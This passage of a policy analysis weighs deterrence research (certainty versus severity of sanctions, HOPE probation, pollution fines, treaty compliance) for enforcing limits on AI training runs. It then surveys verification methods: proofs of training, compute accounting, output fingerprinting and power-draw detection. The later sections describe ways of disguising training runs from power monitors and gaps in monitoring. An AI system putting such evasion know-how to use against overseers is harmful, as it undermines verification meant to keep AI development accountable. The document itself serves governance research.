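Both studies of 18-year-olds are usually cited as evidence against severity as a deterrent, but they also bear on the certainty of punishment after arrest. At 18, a conviction becomes more likely to lead to jail, so that certainty rises along with the sentence. If teenagers hardly react to the two increases together, that is mild evidence that certainty after arrest doesn't deter them much either.

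Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, was closer to a pure test of severity. Federal prosecutors took over gun cases involving people with a felony record, who then faced much longer sentences than they would have under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed a similar trend, and adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones. They found no apparent effect.

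Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters very little and perhaps not at all. In his account, crime falls considerably when a short sentence replaces no penalty, but further increases matter less and less, so moving from 20 years to 25 makes hardly any difference. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions, though they called the evidence for deterrence as a whole mixed.

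Nagin's curve is steep for mild penalties, where making a penalty somewhat larger or smaller changes behaviour, and flat for penalties as severe as three-strikes sentences, where changes in severity hardly matter. A regime of small fines would therefore have to set their size more carefully than a regime of enormous fines would.

The size of the effects also complicates the usual summary that certainty deters more than severity. Doubling the patrols in Minneapolis cut crime calls by at most 13 per cent, whereas the threat of 25 years in prison cut arrests in California by about 20 per cent. The two studies measured different things in different people, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Nagin's case against long sentences rests partly on their cost, and on how many studies find no effect, rather than on showing that severity can never deter as much as certainty.

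### Swift, certain and mild penalties

Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski tested a combination much closer to the AI proposal in an experiment that randomly assigned people with unpaid court fines to different methods of collection. The imminent threat of jail led people to pay, even when the stay would be short, and the researchers called the effect "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that they could have called it the miracle of certainty, since anyone who failed to pay was very likely to be jailed. He takes the name as a reminder that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant, though it need not be draconian.

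The best-known trial of the idea began in 2004, when Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). In ordinary probation, a person may miss several appointments and fail several drug tests with little consequence, until an officer asks the judge to send them to prison for years. Alm warned probationers in open court that every violation would bring a prompt stay in jail, usually of a few days. They had to phone a hotline each weekday morning to find out whether they faced a drug test that day.

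*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomised trial of 493 probationers. After a year, 21 per cent of those in HOPE had a new arrest, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, and the ordinary group failed 46 per cent. Judges revoked probation for 7 per cent of the HOPE group and 15 per cent of the ordinary group, so the stricter programme sent fewer people to prison.

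The effects in Honolulu were very large, but a larger trial did not reproduce them. In *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or to ordinary probation, and followed them for an average of 650 days. New arrests overall were about the same in both groups, although drug arrests fell at one site and property arrests at another.

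Lattimore and colleagues rated the new sites' faithfulness to the model as good to excellent, which counts against bad management as the explanation for the difference in results. Alm himself may have mattered. He invented the programme and was persuasive in court, so probationers may have responded to him as well as to the rule. The comparison groups may also have differed. If ordinary probation in Honolulu was unusually lax, HOPE changed more there than in places whose officers already responded to violations. This would fit deterrence theory well, since adding certainty should help most where there was little of it. None of these three explanations is established, and the four-site trial is the better guide to how a new programme is likely to perform because it was larger and more varied.

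Neither HOPE nor the experiment with fines can separate the effect of certainty from that of speed, because each combined the two. A review of deterrence research by the consultancy NSI (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. The evidence on speed alone is thin, as Nagin noted.

Mild penalties were enough for some people in both programmes, but the courts imposing them had overwhelming power over offenders. A probationer who ignored a three-day jail term would face a judge who could impose years in prison and police who could fetch him from his house. An AI regime that spread small sanctions over many weak bodies would lack that backing.

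### Doubts about the comparison

Mendes doubts that certainty deters more than severity. In *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, she argues that researchers cannot tell from data on whole states whether criminals enjoy risk, because attitudes to risk belong to individuals. Unless researchers make an assumption about those attitudes, she sees no theoretical reason for certainty and severity to carry different weights in such data.

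She then argues that the larger weight such studies find for certainty may itself be an illusion. Using figures from 1970, she fitted a model of the form

ln(crime rate) = a + b₁ ln(arrests / offences) + b₂ ln(convictions / arrests) + b₃ ln(time served)

with controls for unemployment and the non-white share of the population. For robbery, in 31 states, b₁ was −1.871, b₂ was −0.963 and b₃ was −0.676, so the arrest rate seemed to matter almost three times as much as the time served. But arrests appear twice, above the line in the first fraction and below it in the second. Their net effect is therefore b₁ − b₂, or −1.871 + 0.963 = −0.908 (her paper prints −0.924). For burglary, in 32 states, the net effect of arrests shrinks to −0.051, far below the −0.310 for time served.

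When she entered the numbers of arrests, convictions and offences separately, only time served still had a significant deterrent effect, with coefficients of −0.401 for robbery and −0.280 for burglary.

Her algebra, however, gives the effect of extra arrests while the number of convictions stays the same, which means arrests that never lead to a conviction. It would be no surprise if those deterred less. Her final model also uses the number of offences to explain the number of offences per head, which leaves little for arrests to explain. Her critique adds to the case against the early statistics, which Durlauf and Nagin had already found inadequate. But it doesn't apply to the studies of terror alerts or the Minneapolis patrols, in which researchers never divided arrests by offences.

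Still, she identifies a real weakness. No study of police or prisons raises certainty and severity by the same proportion for the same people, but a laboratory experiment can. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2012) had volunteers decide whether to comply with a regulation, at the risk of an inspection and a fine. Friesen raised either the chance of punishment or the size of the fine, so that the expected penalty rose by the same amount in both cases. Raising the fine deterred more violations than raising the chance of punishment.

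That is what Becker's model predicts for people who dislike risk. Friesen's volunteers knew the exact probabilities, had time to think and could lose only modest sums. A burglar doesn't know the probabilities, and NIJ suggests that longer sentences deter so little partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A company deciding whether to hide a training run would have lawyers to tell it the maximum fine, so in this respect it would be more like the volunteers than the burglar. If that similarity is what matters, the general finding about crime could be reversed for AI developers.

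Another dispute is whether people's estimates of the risk of punishment rise when the actual risk does. A patrol deters people only if they notice it and raise their estimate. Surveys find that people who think punishment is likely report less offending or less intention to offend. But Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, deny that earlier research has shown that estimates rise with the actual risk, and they accuse prominent reviewers of dismissing unfavourable studies on methodological grounds. The patrol experiments are some evidence that estimates do rise, because crime fell and it is hard to see how patrols could deter anyone who hadn't noticed them. Still, an increase in the actual risk should deter nobody if nobody hears about it. A verifier who could catch hidden runs by a secret method would therefore have to choose between keeping the method secret and using it as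 a deterrent, unless it could prove its ability without revealing how the method worked.

### Detection rates in the studies

Ordinary criminals are far from certain to be punished. Mendes's data give a rough idea of how rarely they were punished. The last column below is the product of the two averages before it.

| US states, 1970 | Offences cleared by arrest | Convictions per arrest | Implied chance of conviction |
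|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 34% (range 19–51%) | 19% | about 6% |
| Burglary | 20% (range 13–28%) | 5% | about 1% |

Even in the state best at catching robbers, about half of recorded robberies led to no arrest. Counting unrecorded crimes would lower arrest rates further. When a city adds officers or patrols, it presumably raises offenders' chance of arrest slightly from a low or middling level.

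People may respond to a small increase in a low chance of getting caught for reasons that don't apply when the chance is already high. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes Durlauf and Nagin's suggestion that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If an offender thinks his chance of getting caught is very low, a small increase could have a large effect on him. This suggestion gives no reason to expect an equally large effect from raising the chance from 90 to 99 per cent.

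The offences differ too. Many robberies and assaults are impulsive, and most thefts bring in little, whereas a large training run takes months of planning and might be worth billions. Some evidence does cover more deliberate offences, including a meta-analysis of 700 studies, summarised by Entorf, with 7,822 estimates covering both certainty and severity. The results for speeding, tax evasion, serious theft and fraud agreed best with deterrence theory, with median t-values between −2.0 and −2.2, around the usual threshold for statistical significance. For manslaughter and drug dealing, the median was zero. Although a t-value measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise rather than its size, the pattern fits Bentham's expectation that people calculate most when money is at stake.

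Only the experiment with fines and the HOPE trials brought punishment close to certain, and their results conflict. Offenders also stood to gain very little by breaking the rules, such as a few hundred dollars in unpaid fines or a weekend of drug use.

The low probabilities also matter for the finding on severity. If the chance of a sanction is 1 per cent, adding $1 million to a fine raises the expected sanction by only $10,000. If the chance is 95 per cent, it raises it by $950,000. Burglars may ignore longer sentences partly because so few burglars serve one. A developer who was almost sure to be caught would have much more reason to consider the size of the fine.

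## Does the finding hold for companies and governments?

Companies respond to the risk of punishment, but the evidence does not show that certainty matters more to them than severity. Scholars still disagree about whether punishment explains much of governments' behaviour. Companies and governments are the offenders that matter for AI rules, because only they are likely to carry out a very large training run. They can often pay fines that would ruin an individual offender, so findings about street crime may not apply to them.

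### Reviews of corporate crime

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) gathered 265 studies of how laws, inspections and sanctions affect illegal conduct by companies or by employees acting for them. They converted the results into effect sizes so they could be compared across studies. One type of effect size is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. In this review, a positive figure means that more enforcement went with less offending.

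Fines and other punitive sanctions had no clear deterrent effect on companies. Ten effect sizes gave an average correlation of 0.083, and two studies that followed companies over time gave an average of −0.053. These results could both be due to chance. The results for regulatory policy, which includes inspections and the agency's resources, contradicted each other. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in favour of deterrence, but eighteen correlations averaged −0.061. Only combinations of several measures worked consistently, and their average correlation of 0.114 for companies means they accounted for little more than one per cent of the variation in offending.

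Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works*, reached much the same conclusion from 58 studies. They think consistent inspections, with some cooperation or education, may reduce offending substantially, but they expect a mixture of measures to work best.

Neither review compares the effects of certainty and severity. A likelier fine and a larger fine both count as punitive sanctions, while inspections, which raise the chance of being caught, come under regulatory policy. The averages also combine offences as different as price-fixing, unsafe workplaces and missing paperwork. Rorie, Alper and colleagues used data from their own earlier work to argue in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018) that applying meta-analysis to such a loosely defined subject is problematic. A weak average could hide strong deterrence for some offences and none for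 others, so studies of a single kind of violation are more informative.

Simpson and colleagues also suggest that companies and their managers may react differently to punishment. They borrow Kenneth Boulding's comparison of a corporation to an elephant that plods along, oblivious to its riders. A manager responsible for compliance can lose their job over a violation that costs the company very little.

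### Fines for water pollution

Economists have studied pollution closely, partly because large American plants must report what they discharge into rivers. Gray and Shimshack reviewed this research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (2011) and found that enforcement substantially reduces later violations, both at the plant the regulator targets and at others.

Fines are a small part of what enforcement costs a polluter. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made 19,000 inspections in fiscal year 2011. Companies paid $168 million in fines, but enforcement also required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than a hundred times as much.

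Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill reported its discharges every month, and inspectors visited about once a year. In an average month, roughly 2 per cent of mills exceeded a limit, and few of these violations led to a sanction. But when a regulator fined a mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds over the following year.

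Almost all of this fall in violations came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to impose fines. This alone cut violations by about 64 per cent in the first year and 27 per cent in the second, and the fined mill reacted only slightly more than its neighbours. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine did.

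Because mills reported their own discharges, regulators already knew about most violations. Other mills therefore learned little from a fine about their chance of being caught, but much about what would happen afterwards. Nagin found almost no research on that later stage for street crime, but it seems to matter a lot for paper mills. This is evidence against relying on detection alone. If verifiers exposed nine in ten hidden training runs and nobody was penalized, developers would presumably learn that getting caught has no consequences.

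The existence of a fine mattered more than its size. A 1 per cent larger fine lowered violations by about 0.11 per cent, so doubling the fine would lower them by roughly 7 per cent. That favours certainty over severity, but only eight of the 23 authorities in the sample imposed any fines for these pollutants. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, also object that Shimshack and Ward's measure of severity, the money value of fines, mixes how often regulators impose fines with how large they are.

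The system of modest fines for polluting also depends on the threat of prison for employees who deliberately falsify discharge reports. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, which suggests that most reports were honest. Hiding a training run is more like falsifying a report than openly exceeding a discharge limit, so this precedent does not obviously favour mild sanctions for concealment.

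Companies can also limit how much they lose to a penalty. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, cites a study of 2,000 chemical facilities in which subsidiaries released more toxic substances than other facilities. One possible reason is that liability rules protect their parent companies. A developer could similarly assign a hidden run to a subsidiary with few assets.

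### Continuous monitoring and automatic penalties

The closest precedent for near-certain detection with automatic penalties is the Acid Rain Program, which the US Congress created in 1990 to reduce sulphur dioxide from power plants. The government caps total emissions and issues tradable allowances, each permitting one ton. After each year, every plant must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions.

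Plants must measure their emissions with continuous monitors or an EPA-approved alternative. They record data every hour and report it electronically every quarter. EPA also runs programmes to check the gases that technicians use to calibrate the monitors and the competence of the people who test the chimneys. When a monitor fails, federal rules require the missing data to be replaced with estimates that err on the high side, so a plant has little to gain by switching it off.

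A plant that emits more than its allowances cover must pay a penalty for each excess ton, even if no court has found it at fault. The penalty is $2,000 a ton adjusted for inflation, which came to $3,941 in 2018 (Lion, *Acid Rain Excess Emissions Penalty Adjusted for 2018*). The statute also requires the agency to deduct the excess tons from the plant's allowances for a later year (GovInfo).

For each uncovered ton, the plant saves the price of the allowance it didn't buy. Allowances mostly cost between $100 and $200 until 2003, and the price then rose to about $1,600 at the end of 2005. A violator caught by the agency paid the penalty and also lost a later allowance. The table applies Becker's rule to approximate figures, assuming that the later allowance was worth as much as the one the plant didn't buy.

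| | Gain per ton | Penalty per ton | Total loss if caught | Lowest certainty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | $150 | $2,400 | $2,550 | 6% |
| End of 2005 | $1,600 | $3,000 | $4,600 | 35% |

A plant that exceeded its allowances by 1,000 tons in the late 1990s would have saved about $150,000 and paid a penalty of $2.4 million. The penalty was 16 times the gain, though it was mild in absolute terms because a large electricity company could easily afford it.

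Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins's *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) puts compliance with the system at nearly 100 per cent. EPA's *SO2 and NOx Emissions, Compliance, and Market Analyses* (2015) reports perfect compliance in 2012, although that year is a weak test because allowances cost almost nothing.

The programme cannot show whether monitoring or the size of the penalty produced this record, because detection was almost certain and the penalty was far above the gain from a violation. On Becker's arithmetic, even a one-in-ten chance of being caught would have been enough to deter violations in the late 1990s. The programme does show that the combination works without threatening a company's existence. The high prices of 2005 come closer to testing certainty, because a plant that expected to be caught only one time in four would then have profited from cheating.

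Power plants were also easier to police than AI developers would be. Regulators knew where the plants were, so they didn't have to search for hidden facilities. A plant could also always comply by buying allowances, so it could gain no more from cheating than their market price. AI developers would have a similar way to comply with a duty to declare, but not with a ban.

The programme also had stronger sanctions available. Under the rule in J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025), a plant's owners can still face additional fines after paying the automatic penalty. Stronger sanctions also backed Hawaii's brief jail terms.

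### Violations on unmonitored days

Another part of American air-pollution law shows what can happen when polluters know about gaps in monitoring. The law limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air, but many official monitors measured them only one day in six, on a schedule that EPA published in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to estimate particle levels near these monitors on both monitored and unmonitored days.

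He found the air was about 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days. The difference was greater when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped improve the readings. They had a motive, because areas that break the standard face stricter regulation.

The average effect is small, so most pollution evidently did not move to unmonitored days. Many sources, such as traffic, could hardly have responded to the schedule. Even so, an average detection rate can mislead. If EPA had chosen one day in six at random, a polluter would have had a one-in-six chance of being measured every day. The published schedule made measurement certain on some days and impossible on the rest, so anyone able to shift emissions could do so without risk. Inspections of paper mills were also fairly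 predictable. Shimshack and Ward report that inspectors had to talk with the managers beforehand and that purely random inspections were prohibited.

A developer hiding a training run would look for gaps in monitoring, so deterrence depends on its chance of being caught in the best hiding place available to it. Suppose a verifier detects every violation in monitored facilities, which contain 95 per cent of the world's AI chips, and none elsewhere. A run on a randomly chosen chip would almost certainly be detected, but a developer with access to the other 5 per cent would have no chance of being caught there.

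### When a fine becomes a price

Even perfect detection can fail to deter violations if the penalty is too small. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, whenever they were more than ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing.

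Detection was practically certain because the teacher was waiting with the child. Yet late arrivals rose at the centres that introduced the fine and settled at about twice their previous level. Parents kept coming late after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week.

Becker's model can explain why the fine didn't stop parents from coming late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so for many parents the extra time was probably worth more than the 10-shekel fine. But the model can't explain why lateness increased, since a fine should only make a violation less attractive. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents may have been unsure how the centre would react if they were late too often, and took the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. Or the fine may have changed what lateness meant to them. Parents who once felt guilty about imposing on a teacher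 could now see themselves as customers buying extra care.

American chemical plants showed signs of an effect similar to the one seen in parents. Earnhart and Friesen studied the plants' discharges from 1995 to 2001, allowing the effect of certainty to depend on severity and vice versa. The published study, Earnhart and Friesen (2023), reports that when both were high, increasing either reduced pollution, and certainty had the larger effect. When both were low, increasing either was counterproductive. One explanation in their 2014 draft is that threats weaken managers' own wish to obey the law, and a weak threat does not create enough fear to make up for that.

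The draft also examines a case close to the proposal for AI, where certainty is at its highest level in the data and severity is at its lowest. There, larger fines reduced pollution but more frequent fines did not, and pollution rose when regulators fined other plants more often. If this result is right, a regime that already detects nearly every violation but barely punishes them should increase its penalties.

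The result is fragile, however. It appears with only one of Earnhart and Friesen's three measures of enforcement, and the other two showed no significant effects. Most observations also came from plants that faced weak enforcement, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when sanctions are likely.

Other direct comparisons disagree as well. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2012), environmental managers at regulated businesses faced hypothetical choices and responded equally to likelier fines and larger ones. Becker's model predicts this for people who are indifferent to risk. Friesen's laboratory volunteers had responded more to larger fines, whereas certainty had the stronger effect at the mills.

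Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant that wanted to emit another ton could buy an allowance. If it emitted the ton without one, it paid far more and still had to give up an allowance later. This kept the fine from becoming a price for extra emissions. An AI rule could likewise require more than a fine. A developer caught hiding a run would pay, disclose the run and then carry out the safety tests it had tried to avoid.

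### Why states keep treaties

Few bodies can fine a state the way a regulator fines a paper mill. In *On Compliance* (1993), the international law specialists Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that this matters less than people suppose, because states usually keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate the terms, so treaties tend to suit their interests. Following an agreed rule also saves officials from reconsidering every decision, and most officials feel some obligation to keep their country's word.

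Chayes and Chayes blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change what happens inside a country. They thought sanctions for such failures were costly and seldom useful. They preferred to manage compliance by making each state's conduct visible, resolving disputes about what the rules mean, and helping governments that lack the means to comply.

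Punishment would not fix the cause of some violations of AI rules. Two governments might honestly disagree about how to count the computation in a training run that reuses an older model, or a small country's regulator might not employ anyone able to audit a data centre.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and that punishment had contributed little to it, but denied that punishment was therefore unnecessary. States may comply because most of the treaties they sign require little more than they would have done anyway.

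Downs and colleagues measured the depth of a treaty by how far it changes what states would otherwise do. In Becker's terms, a deeper treaty raises g, the gain from breaking it. For example, when two countries agree to larger tariff cuts, each gains more by secretly protecting its own industries while selling freely to the other, and only the threat of a correspondingly larger punishment will restrain it.

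High compliance is weak evidence that fines don't matter. In an average month, about 98 per cent of the paper mills complied and regulators seldom fined the rest, yet a single fine eliminated most of the remaining violations. High compliance can also mean that the rules demand little. The chemical plants discharged, on average, less than a third of what their permits allowed, so complying can't have been much of a sacrifice for many of them.

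But Downs and colleagues' position is difficult to test. Measuring a treaty's depth requires knowing what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. If states keep an apparently demanding treaty without any threat of punishment, a defender of the theory can always reply that the treaty must have been shallow. A fair test would need an estimate of how burdensome compliance would be, made before anyone knows whether states will comply.

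Comparing treaties with strong and weak enforcement doesn't settle the dispute either. Negotiators are likely to demand strong enforcement where they expect cheating, so treaties with strong enforcement could have more violations than those with weak enforcement even if enforcement reduces cheating. A crime wave can distort the statistics on punishment in a similar way.

The two sides agree more about detection than about punishment. Chayes and Chayes argue that openness both exposes cheats and reassures states that others are keeping the agreement. If a government would hide a training run mainly because it feared a rival was already hiding one, near-certain detection would remove much of that fear, and so reduce the gain from cheating as well as make a sanction more likely. Detection would not reduce the gain for a government that wanted to be ahead whatever its rivals did. For such a government,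 a ban on training the most capable models would be a very deep agreement, and the threatened punishment would have to be correspondingly severe.

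## How certain can detection of an undeclared training run be?

A verifier could probably catch most undeclared training runs in data centres that it monitors closely, but it would be much less likely to find a data centre it doesn't know about. Neither kind of detection is routine today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find out whether developers have disclosed every relevant run.

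Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims that a verifier has to check:

- Developers have described their declared uses of AI chips accurately.
- Those declared uses comply with the rules.
- Nobody is using chips in known data centres for large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips, with which to break the rules.

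If all four claims are true, nobody is using thousands of chips for months in a way that breaks the rules. An undeclared run in a monitored facility makes the third claim false, and one in a hidden facility makes the fourth false. Cryptographic proofs of training help mainly with the first claim, so on their own they would not detect an undeclared run.

### What a proof of training establishes

A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that a developer carried out a declared run as described, without revealing the model or the data. Nobody can yet produce one for a large model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published a blueprint in June 2026 that would work in three steps:

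1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of its data, its training procedure and the model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. It changes if the data change, but nobody can work backwards from it to the data.
2. During training, the chips produce fingerprints of intermediate results. Devices attached to the network cables do the same for the data that passes between machines.
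3. Once these records are fixed, an auditor picks parts of the run at random. The developer runs those parts again and proves that the declared procedure gives the recorded results.

For a compute threshold, the most useful feature is a running total. The developer promises in advance to stay below a set number of operations. The proof for each step adds that step's operations to the total and checks that the total is still under the limit.

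Auditors can reduce their work by checking a random sample of the numbers in a recorded result. If a fraction d of the numbers is wrong and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of missing every error is (1 − d)^k. When 1 per cent are wrong, checking 460 finds an error 99 times in 100. Peigné and colleagues propose checking 4,605, which lowers the chance of missing every error to about one in 10^20.

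They estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Baker and colleagues had reported an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training. The new figure is much lower because the developer proves only random samples, and because the proof checks results instead of repeating the whole computation. Most of the remaining cost comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time. The estimate for that part is based on tests of a much smaller model on eight chips, so the total at full scale is a projection.

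Peigné and colleagues expect that a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the calculation used to work out how to adjust each weight. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for even a million weights, whereas Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. They presumably mean proofs that use the same arithmetic as AI chips, because other researchers have proved single training steps for larger models after converting them to simpler arithmetic. If the backpropagation problem cannot be solved, they would have to redesign the whole protocol.

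The blueprint also doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each word, training by reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres, all of which are common in building leading models. Peigné and colleagues think they can add each of these without starting again.

Proving how well a finished model performs takes less computation than proving every step of its training. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the developer commit to a model before an auditor chooses test material, and the developer then proves how well the model does on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation they tested took 131 seconds to prove. They consider it impractical today to prove every step of training a large language model, and cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network. At that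 speed, a million steps would take more than 28 years.

A proof about a finished model may help an auditor test whether the model is safe or capable, but it doesn't show how much computation was used to train the model. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would still need either a proof about the training run itself or some other check on the chips.

### Accounting for every chip

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, and the developer proves that it used 12,000 of them for 100 days on a declared run that complied with the rules. Even a flawless proof would not show what the other 8,000 chips were doing. To rule out a second run, the verifier must account for all 20,000 chips by checking that declared work and confirmed idle time add up to their total capacity.

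Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. They prefer counting chip use to counting electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up so little space that a verifier could hardly track them.

The most direct method would be a meter inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari says engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He finds that the tools a treaty would need most, including secure meters and proofs of training, are among the least mature of the 20 he reviewed.

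Verifiers can also estimate how much computing a data centre has done from its energy use. The same amount of electricity can support different amounts of computation, depending on the task and the equipment, which leaves a margin in which undeclared work could go unnoticed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) suggests narrowing this margin by repeating the declared work on the verifier's own hardware and measuring how much energy it uses. Some error would remain, because the verifier's chips, software and cooling would differ from those in the monitored facility.

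Other researchers would monitor the data leaving the building instead, because a hidden run is of little use to its owner if the results can't get out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable between a group of chips and the outside world to fingerprint all the data that passes through. An auditor could later ask to check the underlying data in a secure facility. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their method applies only to chips that the owner has declared.

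*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a check in which the verifier picks some outgoing data at random and the developer has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have produced something very close to it. The closer the match, the less room there is in the outgoing data to hide the results of undeclared work.

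Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. If a verifier could limit unexplained outgoing data to one kilobyte a second, sending out a model of that size would take more than 25 years. A limit of one megabyte a second would be much too loose, because the transfer would take only nine or ten days. Even a tight limit might not stop smaller secrets from getting out, such as the discovery that a new training method works, which would fit in a few sentences. The paper describes the design and a plan to build a prototype, so nobody yet knows how tight a limit is achievable.

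All these systems need somebody to guard the equipment. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that inspectors control who enters the data centre, check the wiring, and audit mainly by repeating random samples of the work in a sealed-off computing facility. Zero-knowledge proofs are his second choice, to use if they mature. Baker and colleagues similarly think that a determined violator could probably get around most technical methods until researchers have developed and tested them much further.

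### What power meters can detect

A verifier can install power meters outside the chips and use them without trusting the operator's records. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often a verifier using power monitoring would mistake other work for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave estimates that October, but they came from simulated data.

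When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute for a moment and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a fairly steady rhythm. Answering users' questions, known as inference, normally produces a much less regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The program needs only about two power readings a second.

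When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected it in at least 96 per cent of the five-minute periods that contained it. The program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the periods in which the data centre was doing its declared work.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising a run, at various strengths. The program still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute periods in 43 of the 46 settings. The best disguise they found hid up to 73 per cent of the periods, but a real training run lasts much longer than five minutes. When the program combined the evidence from successive periods, it caught 44 per cent of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 innocent day-long records, which is consistent with the 0.1 per cent limit they had set.

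A longer watch would not catch almost every run, because a run that is hard to recognise one day is usually just as hard to recognise the next. For 25 of the 200 disguised runs, the evidence did not build up over time and the test would never have flagged them, so its limit against this disguise is about 88 per cent. If each day instead brought an independent 87 per cent chance of detection, only about one run in 500 would go undetected for three days.

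An 88 per cent chance of detection falls short of near-certainty, but it might be enough to deter cheating. By Becker's arithmetic, if every detection led to a sanction, the penalty would need to be only about 14 per cent larger than the gain. Disguising a run also takes more computation. In small-scale training tests, a disguised run needed 93 per cent more to produce a model as good as an undisguised run would. If the same is true of large models, an operator would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as long, which would reduce the gain from cheating and give other detection methods more time to work.

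These percentages come from a model of a data centre's power use, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested their program on a real data centre. They based the model's training part on published measurements but had to construct the inference part themselves. The program detects the rhythm that training usually causes, not training itself, so some innocent work with a regular cycle would also set it off.

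The program is also weaker for compute thresholds, because many data centres would be allowed to train small models, and training these produces a rhythm too. The meter cannot reliably measure the size of a run, so it is better suited to checking that a data centre does no training than to checking that each run stays below 10^25 operations.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used only 23.4 hours of real measurements. His program learned the pattern of electric current that permitted work produces and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. In a continuous test it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

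The monitor also raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate each sensor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work at the start. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

### Finding hidden facilities

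A verifier must know where the chips are before meters and proofs can help. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as violations require less computation, finding hidden facilities will become impossible before the other parts of verification do.

One approach is to follow the chips from the factory. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as H100s, they would fill 100 facilities of 10,000 chips each.

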